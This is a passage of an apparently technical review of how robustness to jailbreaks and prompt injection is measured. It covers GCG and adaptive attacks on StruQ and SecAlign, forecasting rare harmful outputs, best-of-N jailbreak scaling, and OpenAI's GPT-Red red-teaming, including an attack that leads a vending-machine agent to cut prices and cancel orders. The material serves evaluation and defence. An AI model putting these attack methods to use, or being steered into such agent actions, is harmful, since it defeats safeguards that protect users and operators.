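The original tests mostly used a single hidden instruction. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested the released Llama-3 models on two benchmarks with many different hidden instructions. OpenPromptInjection combines seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. MMLU-PI, which Jia and colleagues built, hides one multiple-choice question inside another.

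GCG scored 0.72 against SecAlign on MMLU-PI and 0.24 on OpenPromptInjection. A score of 1 means the model completed the hidden task perfectly every time. An adapted version of GCG that imitated the defences' formatting scored 0.88 and 0.46. The samples were small, with 25 cases for MMLU-PI and 50 for OpenPromptInjection.

The high scores on MMLU-PI may be partly due to the question format. The user's question and the hidden one are both answered with a letter, so GCG can succeed by pushing the model towards the wrong letter, even if the model never follows the hidden instruction. This still manipulates the model, but it is easier than making the model abandon its task.

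Jia and colleagues also found that the defended models did worse on ordinary tasks, which no attack loss would measure. On the OpenPromptInjection tasks, the undefended model scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48. On MMLU-PI, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and 0.34 with SecAlign. SecAlign's developers had reported little loss of quality, based mainly on how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

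#### A different attack objective

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, attacked SecAlign with a search guided at first by the model's attention to the hidden instruction, and only later by the usual loss. They ran it and ordinary GCG on 40 cases, with the same number of steps and the same number of tokens for the attacker to choose:

| Tokens the attacker could choose | GCG, Llama-3-8B | Attention-based, Llama-3-8B | GCG, Mistral-7B | Attention-based, Mistral-7B |
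|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The original tests allowed 20 tokens. At that length, SecAlign's Llama-3 model still resisted four out of five attacks, so the headline attack success rate of 57.5% depends on five extra tokens. The extra tokens also went in a new position, before the hidden instruction, so length may not explain the whole increase. On Mistral, changing only the objective at the start of the search raised the success rate from 32.5% to 75%, with no extra tokens.

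Pandya and colleagues also found that gradients barely helped GCG in this setting. They compared GCG with a search that drew candidate tokens at random but still kept the one with the lowest loss. Over 50 examples, the average difference between the two searches' best losses was close to zero, though on individual runs either search could do much better than the other, depending on the starting text. Uninformative gradients are a possible sign of gradient masking, but they don't prove that SecAlign caused it. Geisler and colleagues had already found that random candidates could work well on ordinary models if the search chose among them with a better objective.

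### The order held, but the level did not

Yang and colleagues went further with an audit that gave the attack access to copies of the model saved during its defensive training, which normally only the developer has. The audit succeeded on 88% of cases against SecAlign's Llama-3 model, so successful suffixes existed for most of them. Ordinary GCG succeeded on only 12% with the same number of steps, so its failure to find those suffixes was not simply due to stopping too early.

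StruQ also did worse in the new tests than in the original ones. The table compares the two defences under each attack run on both. The figures for the two benchmarks are average scores, as percentages.

| Test | StruQ, Llama-3-8B | SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | StruQ, Mistral-7B | SecAlign, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original report | 4% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| GCG, consistent templates | 26% or 42% | 6% | 88% | 18% |
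| GCG, Pandya's 40 cases | 57.5% | 12.5% | 70% | 32.5% |
| GCG, OpenPromptInjection | 80% | 24% | not run | not run |
| GCG, MMLU-PI | 88% | 72% | not run | not run |
| Adapted GCG, OpenPromptInjection | 100% | 46% | not run | not run |
| Adapted GCG, MMLU-PI | 100% | 88% | not run | not run |
| Audit with saved checkpoints | 100% | 88% | 100% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues' paper gives two different figures for StruQ on Llama-3 with consistent templates, but both are well above SecAlign's 6%.

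SecAlign was more robust than StruQ in every row, as GCG's loss had indicated. A developer could have used the loss to choose correctly between the two defences for this kind of attack, but would have been badly wrong to conclude from the high loss that SecAlign was nearly unbreakable. SecAlign's advantage shrank under the strongest attack. In the audit, the two Mistral models differed by only 2 cases out of 50, which could easily be chance.

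StruQ sometimes resisted handwritten injections better than SecAlign did. In SecAlign's own paper, a standard handwritten attack placed at the end of the data succeeded 6.5% of the time against SecAlign and 0.1% against StruQ, although that version of StruQ also gave much poorer answers to legitimate requests. Jia and colleagues found smaller differences in the same direction with another handwritten attack, which scored 0.06 against SecAlign and 0.03 against StruQ on OpenPromptInjection. When they adapted that attack to the defences, SecAlign did better than StruQ.

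All the optimisation-based results assume that the attacker has the model's weights and knows the full prompt. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues made this assumption to test SecAlign's limits, and they note that real attackers rarely have such access. They also say that SecAlign can't provide complete security and that future attacks may evade it.

But some of the weaknesses remain under more realistic conditions. Yang and colleagues found a single suffix on SecAlign's Llama-3 model and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which uses an improved version of the defence. The attack succeeded 63.9% of the time without access to that model's weights. Suffixes from ordinary GCG never succeeded, nor did suffixes found on Mistral or Qwen models.

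### Training on what a weak search finds

If a developer trains on the suffixes that a standard search produces, the model may improve against that search and remain weak against better ones. Yang and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They trained SecAlign's Llama-3 model further on 30 examples, using three versions of the training data, and then repeated the audit on 20 other cases:

| Further training | Success rate of the audit |
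|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Hidden instructions without a suffix | 95% |
| Hidden instructions with suffixes from ordinary GCG | 85% |
| Hidden instructions with suffixes from the audit | 50% |

Suffixes from ordinary GCG added little. Most of them had already failed against this model, so training on them had little to correct. Training on suffixes from the stronger attack halved that attack's success rate. With only 20 cases, the drop from 95% to 85% is two cases and could be chance, but the drop to 50% is too large for that. Yang and colleagues used the same hidden instruction in training and testing, so the improvement may not extend to other instructions.

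The experiment suggests that if a standing score uses a fixed search, developers who train on that search's output could soon stop gaining real robustness, even if the score keeps improving. Training on stronger attacks helped more, but the updated model still failed half the time.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they had trained further to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary GCG succeeded 56% of the time and the audit 68%, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Ordinary GCG therefore underestimated the model's weakness again, but by much less than on SecAlign. One reason may be that ordinary safety training suppresses the attacker's output less directly than SecAlign does. The gap between GCG and a judge-based objective was larger for circuit breakers, another jailbreak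 defence.

### Choosing checkpoints by the score

A developer who uses the score only to choose a checkpoint optimizes for it less strongly, because the choice is limited to models that training has already produced. The chosen checkpoint's score will still tend to overstate its robustness. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally robust and their measured losses differ only through random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest loss will be about 1.9 above the average, although that checkpoint is no safer than the others. With 1,000 checkpoints, the gap would be about 3.2.

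If the checkpoints do differ in robustness, choosing by the score brings some real improvement. With normally distributed values and independent errors, the expected share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of true robustness / (variance of true robustness + variance of the error)

If both variances are 1, the best of 20 checkpoints will appear about 2.6 better than average, but only about 1.3 of that will be real. Successive checkpoints from one training run are usually similar, so both the real gain and the exaggeration are likely to be smaller than with 20 independent models.

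Beyer and colleagues' tests on circuit-breaker checkpoints are encouraging because the results of low-compute attacks closely tracked those of the full attack suite as training went on. However, those results were success rates, and the researchers didn't use them to select the best-scoring checkpoint and then check whether its advantage lasted.

A developer can correct for random error by scoring the chosen checkpoint again with new requests and, if the score involves a search, new random seeds. This doesn't help if the score is biased. A checkpoint that has shifted from starting its answers with "Sure" towards starting them with "Here" may have a higher loss on every set of requests, and a developer who always releases the highest scorer will keep favouring such changes in wording. To find out whether the highest scorer is safer, the developer has to attack the leading checkpoints with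 methods that don't use the same target, such as PAIR or human testing.

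## Can target probabilities be extrapolated to a determined attacker?

Attacking every candidate model in full takes so much computing time that developers would prefer to run a small test and extrapolate. A loss is a log-probability, so they can measure it on many prompts and project how the best results improve as the number of prompts grows. This gives rough but useful forecasts for an attacker who keeps drawing prompts from the same source. No published test appears to show that this method works for an attacker who searches for better prompts, as GCG does.

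### Forecasting the most effective of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a prompt's elicitation probability p, the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows a particular behaviour. A prompt that seems to fail may still succeed once in a million tries. If the behaviour is writing one fixed sentence, a single forward pass gives p, and −ln p is the same kind of quantity as the starting loss. The paper's target sentences contained harmful information, so they were closer to real harm than an opening such as "Sure, here is".

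A deployed model receives far more prompts than an evaluator can test, and much of the risk comes from the few most effective ones. With 1,000 test prompts, the evaluator can observe the loss that only one prompt in 100 or one in 1,000 falls below, but must extrapolate to estimate the loss that only one in 100,000 falls below.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the maximum of a large number of independent draws approaches one of three standard shapes after rescaling. With one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume this shape for the score

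ψ = −ln(−ln p) = −ln L

where L is the loss. On a logarithmic scale, the tail is then a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) ≈ −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds a constant amount to the score, which multiplies the loss by a constant factor. The theory doesn't guarantee that this score has the Gumbel shape. Jones and colleagues motivate the shape by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls roughly as a power of the computation spent. Picking the best of n prompts is also a form of optimisation, so its loss might fall in the same way.

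Suppose the one-in-100 loss is 20 and the one-in-1,000 loss is 14. The loss has fallen by a factor of 0.7, and the forecast repeats that factor:

| One prompt in | Loss | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | −3.00 | 1 in 485 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 14 | −2.64 | 1 in 1.2 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | −2.28 | 1 in 18,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 1 in 950 | Forecast |

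Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Even if the tail is straight, ten points typically leave an error of about a third in the estimated rate at which the score rises. In the example, an error of that size in either direction would move the last forecast to about 1 in 5,400 or 1 in 240.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

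Fitting a straight line to the highest scores gave an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the straight line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

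The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average error. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to deployments with billions of prompts, but they lacked the resources to check.

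Measuring the probability of a fixed sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). But checking 10,000 prompts this way required at least a million answers. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing that number with importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later used for a similar purpose.

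The same forecasts can estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if each prompt rarely works. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

### Repeated attempts at one request

An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request can also keep retrying it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made random changes to a request's spelling and capitalisation until the model gave a harmful answer or the attack had used up its N attempts. On 159 HarmBench requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% when asked once without changes. The ASR was 41% with 100 altered copies and 78% with 10,000. On many models, success roughly followed a power law:

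−ln(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The two Sonnet figures for altered copies give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, which would put the ASR at about 88% after 100,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

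#### Why the average rises slowly

A power law is surprising here, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The average over many requests falls more slowly because the hard requests hold out. Suppose p is 10% for half the requests and 0.1% for the other half:

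| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | ASR over all requests | Forecast if every request had the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

To make a forecast, an evaluator therefore needs to know how p varies between requests, especially near zero, as well as the average success rate after one attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears in the long run only if the distribution of p near zero also follows a power law. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in Hughes and colleagues' results. It had no group of extremely hard requests, so its ASR rose faster than any power law.

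#### Estimating the curve from fewer attempts

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the observed rates is a poor way to estimate the curve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the points aren't independent because they come from the same attempts, that some are much noisier than others, and that the early part of the curve may not yet follow the long-run trend. They instead fit a distribution of p directly to the number of successes on each request, and make more attempts at the hardest requests.

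Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply a similar method to jailbreaks. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its shape near zero depends on a parameter α, which also determines how fast the remaining failures disappear:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) · (n/N)^α

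If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.50, or 80%. Feng and colleagues tested forecasts from 100 to 1,000 attempts on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, and the average error was 1.66 percentage points. Assuming that each request's observed success rate was its true p gave an error of 12.04 points, mainly because it implies that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never be broken.

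The curves also crossed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often on the first attempt than suffixes from a model trained to write them, but more often by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, one judge scored the random changes at 93% and the suffixes at 75%. Ranking the attacks by their first-attempt success would have been wrong for an attacker who kept trying. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values describe one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge, and may change with any of them.

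The right formula for longer extrapolations is still disputed. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed power law. On one model, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a hundred or more. He assumes a distribution of p in which extremely hard requests are rarer than under a beta distribution. He fitted his formula to 300 answers for each of 100 altered versions of every request, then forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions with one answer each. His forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. Most of his experiments added random noise to the models' token vectors instead of changing the text, so the comparison may not hold exactly for ordinary prompts.

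Biroli also explains why a measured curve can suddenly steepen. With a finite set of requests, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the failures, and the curve then follows that request's exponential. The steepening reflects the size of the test set, so an evaluator shouldn't extrapolate from it.

#### Judges and repeated answers

A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, while the other flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. His formula extrapolated well with either judge, so a forecast can accurately predict a judge's future flags even when most of them are wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unmodified requests, the success rate was 100% by a check for refusal phrases, 50% by a language-model judge, and about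 42% by an informal manual review.

The attempts must also differ. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so resending the prompt adds nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct answers per request divided by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means almost every attempt produced a new answer.

An attacker can achieve a high best-of-N rate without finding a reliable prompt. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful. At that rate, at least one of ten tries succeeds 89% of the time, but all ten succeed about once in 10 million. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how dependable an attack is by the stricter criterion that every attempt must succeed.

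### Prompts outside the sampled distribution

All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. GCG violates this assumption because it chooses each new batch of suffixes based on the losses of the previous batch. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks, and Biroli says his model doesn't describe GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR.

Suppose one in 10²⁰ twenty-token suffixes makes the target likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10⁸⁰ suffixes would work, but a random sample of a million would almost certainly contain none of them. A line fitted to that sample would describe how the loss varies among ordinary random suffixes, so its forecast could be accurate for those suffixes but useless for predicting whether GCG succeeds. GCG might find a working suffix within a few hundred thousand evaluations, because it keeps each improvement and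 builds on it.

Even without a search, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no examples of the trick. A test of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets may be too small to show what happens in the extreme tail. They did not study changes in the kind of prompt, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

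They do not think that searching for bad behaviour solves the problem either. An optimiser may find prompts so unusual that no user would send them, or miss real weaknesses because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. They suggest weighing both kinds of evidence, since each relies on different assumptions. For jailbreaks, the first concern matters less, because an attacker can run the same optimiser and send the unusual prompts it finds.

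Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to plan red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The tester had to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They helped divide a budget between two fixed sources of prompts, but did not predict what a tester would find by refining the prompts.

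### More computation for the search

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how attack success grows as a search runs longer. It used GCG, BEAST and random suffixes to attack Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests used models fine-tuned as classifiers, for example to detect spam. In these tests, an attack succeeded if it turned a correct classification into a wrong one, so scoring the results required no judge.

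Success rose smoothly with attack computation C, roughly according to

log₁₀(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a · log₁₀ C + b

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. While ASR is small, it grows approximately as C^a, so with a slope of 1, doubling the computation doubles the success rate. Near 100%, the remaining failures shrink as C^(−a). Two invented models show why the slope matters:

| Attack computation | Model A, slope 0.5 | Model B, slope 1 |
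|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 units | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 units | 16.9% | 33.4% |
| 1,000 units | 39.2% | 83.4% |

B looks four times as safe in the smallest test but is much easier to break with a large budget. A score measured at one budget would rank the models correctly only for attackers with a similar budget.

Model size had no consistent effect on the curves. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, and larger models tended to have flatter slopes. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to break than one with 124 million. On a password-comparison task, size was almost unrelated to the slope. But in the one test that used harmful requests and safety-trained models, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to their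 safety training.

Adversarial training made attacks much harder. On the spam task, it cut one attack's success rate from about 50% to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation, and the adversarial training used 0.001%. But when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Attacks on larger models needed more computation relative to defence, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

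Each curve applied only to a particular form of attack. Training against GCG suffixes also protected the models from BEAST. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the attack text sat 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably resisted attack text at the start.

Howe and colleagues fitted these lines to completed attacks and did not test whether a fit to the early steps alone predicts the later ones. A smooth curve is therefore only indirect evidence that a short GCG run can predict a long one. Their GCG runs lasted up to 128 steps, while some of the Purple Problem models broke only after more than 500. A better search method would also shift the curve.

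### A slope compared with a starting loss

These methods differ greatly in how much measurement they need and how far researchers have tested them:

| Measurement | Amount of data in the studies | Tested forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | One forward pass per request | None |
| Tail of elicitation probabilities | 100 to 1,000 prompts per topic, one forward pass each | The most effective of up to about 1,000 times as many prompts from the same source |
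| Best-of-N curve | 100 to 1,000 judged answers for each of 159 requests; in Biroli's tests, 30,000 for each of 400 | About 10 times as many attempts; in Biroli's tests, 100 times as many altered prompts |
| Attack computation curve | Up to 128 GCG steps per example, with 128 candidates per step | None |

The tail of elicitation probabilities comes closest to a standing score that takes little compute. Once the evaluator has a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, measuring their losses takes fewer forward passes than ten steps of GCG at Howe and colleagues' settings. The level of the line fitted to the tail shows how close the best tested prompt came to producing harm, and the slope shows how quickly further prompts are likely to get closer. Jones and colleagues did not test whether either number ranks models by their resistance to jailbreaks.

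The choice of measurement matters even more for very robust models. If a short attack never succeeds, its success rate is zero at every step and there is no slope to fit. The losses still vary, so an evaluator can fit a tail to them without observing any harmful answers. But the tail depends on a fixed target sentence, so a developer could game it the same way as the GCG loss.

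## Does the score apply to current deployed systems, and what do evaluators report instead?

Most of the evidence on loss-based scores comes from open chat models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These models start their answer as soon as the request ends, and researchers usually test them without other safeguards. Many systems in use in late 2026 reason before answering, have private weights, run behind separate classifiers or act as agents. Their developers can still compute a loss, but it reflects fewer of the factors that determine whether harm occurs.

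### Reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models write a long internal chain of thought before they respond, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September. The first token after the request is therefore part of the reasoning, and the refusal–affirmation logit gap at that position may be a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse. The outcome may be settled partway through the reasoning, and the opening of the answer may then be almost certain, whether the model refuses or complies.

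The probability that the answer opens with target t is an average over every chain of thought r that the model might write:

p(t | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(t | x, r)

A developer can estimate this by sampling several chains, computing the target's probability after each one, averaging the probabilities and taking the negative logarithm. The estimate can be badly wrong if compliance is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's reasoning chains lead to compliance. The target has a probability of 50% after those chains and one in a billion after any other. Its true probability is then 0.5%, so the true loss is 5.3. Ten samples have a 90% chance of containing no compliant reasoning, in which case the estimated loss would be 20.7.

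The score also loses most of its efficiency advantage, because the model must generate its reasoning before the evaluator can compute the target's probability. After that, direct prompting only requires letting the model finish its answer and judging the result, which adds fairly little work. A developer could skip the reasoning by placing the target straight after the request, but the score would then measure a way of answering that users may never encounter.

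Newer safety training causes another problem for the score because it doesn't always teach refusal. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with its policies. A model can comply by giving only the harmless part of what the user asked for, and that answer might well begin with "Here is". In that case, a low loss on the opening wouldn't show that the model is vulnerable.

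A developer can therefore compute a usable score for a reasoning model, but only with many samples and a target that distinguishes harmful from safe help.

### Closed models

As with the logit gap, outsiders usually can't compute the loss on a closed model. For a reasoning model, they would also need its reasoning traces, and OpenAI treats protecting exact traces as a cyber safety matter in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026).

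The developer can still compute the score. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. After a trial attack, GPT-Red often receives both the target model's output and its token log-likelihoods. OpenAI therefore already computes the kind of numbers a loss is calculated from, although it uses them to guide an attacker and not as a score.

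Outsiders can't check a loss that a developer publishes, but they can check a success rate, at least roughly, by sending prompts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) red-teamed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 this way, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

### Systems with safeguards outside the model

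A deployed system can block an answer that the model was willing to give. OpenAI combines refusals by the model with classifiers that check for harmful content and with later detection of misuse. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations. For a given prompt x,

P(user receives a harmful answer) = P(model writes one) × P(safeguards miss it, given that the model writes one)

The loss concerns only how readily the model writes harmful answers, not how well safeguards block them. Suppose one model writes a harmful answer 10% of the time and its safeguards miss 1% of those answers. Users then receive a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. If another model writes one only 1% of the time but its safeguards miss 20%, users receive one 0.2% of the time. The first system is therefore safer to deploy, even though its model is less safe by itself.

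Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it released before Astra, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Users can retry a prompt on a less capable model, so a test of the whole service has to cover that model too. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so resistance varies between accounts even though the weights are the same.

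A score for the model alone is still useful, because strong outer safeguards can hide a weak model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received several versions of Astra's successor with different safeguards. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on one biological misuse test, while every version with the full safeguards refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test.

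A test of the full system would have missed this weakness. Sending the requests revealed it because the model rarely refused, though a loss might also have revealed it. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30, which shows why evaluators want measurements they can repeat quickly.

A developer can also compute a loss for a classifier, with the verdict "safe" as the target, much as *Claudini* did for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. But adding the model's loss to the classifier's wouldn't give a loss for the whole system. An attacker needs one prompt that works against both, and the prompt that makes the model most compliant may be easy for the classifier to catch.

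### Agents

An agent uses tools to carry out a task, so it can cause harm without writing a harmful answer. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red goals such as making agents leak private data, run untrusted code and delete directories. In one experiment, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

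A developer can compute the probability of one particular harmful action, such as an exact command at a fixed point in a recorded task. This would work as a regression test, because a large rise between two versions would be worth investigating. The SecAlign tests were similar, with "Hacked" as the target.

The loss on one exact command doesn't account for other ways an agent could do the same damage. For example, the agent could delete the same files with a different command or a short program. It could also take a harmless-looking step first, so that the dangerous command becomes likely only later. Wallace and colleagues instead check whether the attack achieved its goal, which covers any route the check can detect.

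### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's recent documents show what one large developer measures in practice. The results in the table are all rates:

| Test | Unit | Earlier result | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks | Share of requests refused | 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection, internal test | Average share of attacks resisted per query | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Indirect prompt injection, test by the security company Gray Swan | Estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% |

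Success rates are much lower per attempt than over 15 attempts. If all 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, and 27.0% to about 2.1%. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks and tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

OpenAI measures jailbreak resistance with a fixed test and an adaptive one, both run without the production safeguards. The fixed test uses prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of these prompts that each model refuses, with a 95% confidence interval.

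Choosing prompts this way makes older models look worse. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each attack has an independent 50% chance of working on either. If the evaluator keeps only the attacks that worked on the first model, and each model always responds the same way to a given prompt, the first fails on every prompt and the second on about half. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower refusal rates of earlier models are expected. A high score on such a test shows that old attacks no longer work, but not how hard it is to find new ones.

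In the adaptive test, attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. OpenAI reports the defence's worst-case success rate, which is the share of cases in which the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. This rate cannot rise as n grows, so it means little unless the attacker's budget is also reported. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had not used these attackers in training.

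In October 2026, OpenAI reported that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test at every attacker budget it tried, according to 鲍 (2026) in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. A consistent ranking across the tested budgets is stronger evidence than a single rate measured at one budget.

Progress has not been steady, however. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted how readily the two models refuse high-risk requests after it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance. Developers therefore need a score that they can compute on every version.

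### GPT-Red

OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. GPT-Red receives a scenario and a goal, writes an attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the response. In training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for attacks that achieved the goal within the rules. It trained the defending models at the same time, rewarding them for resisting the attack and completing their original task. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

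Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. An untrained attacker based on GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red teamers when it couldn't query the defender, and better when it could. GPT-Red had the highest success rate. The researchers note that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

In a separate experiment, attackers that could learn from each response succeeded more often than attackers that used the same number of queries on independent attempts. A forecast based on independent attempts could therefore underestimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds.

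OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against that model fell below 4%, and none of the original human attacks worked. The share of attacks resisted in one difficult class rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 did worse on the strongest attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Its failure rate therefore ranges from under 4% to nearly 50%, even though GPT-Red wrote both sets of attacks.

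These results mostly concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. For those jailbreaks, the reward depends on how close the answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Like a loss on a fixed opening, this reward can distinguish between two failed attacks. It also assesses the whole answer instead of just the opening, but computing it requires generating the answer and having a judge score it.

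If the same attacker is used for both training and testing, models may learn to resist that attacker in particular. OpenAI addressed this for GPT-5.6 by training on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing on the stronger half. For Astra's fixed jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data. Using a separate attacker is a stricter check, because two halves of one attacker's output may share a style.

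In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models. Attacks that worked on one often failed on another. An evaluator who only replays old attacks could therefore overestimate a new model's resistance.

### Reporting results across attack settings

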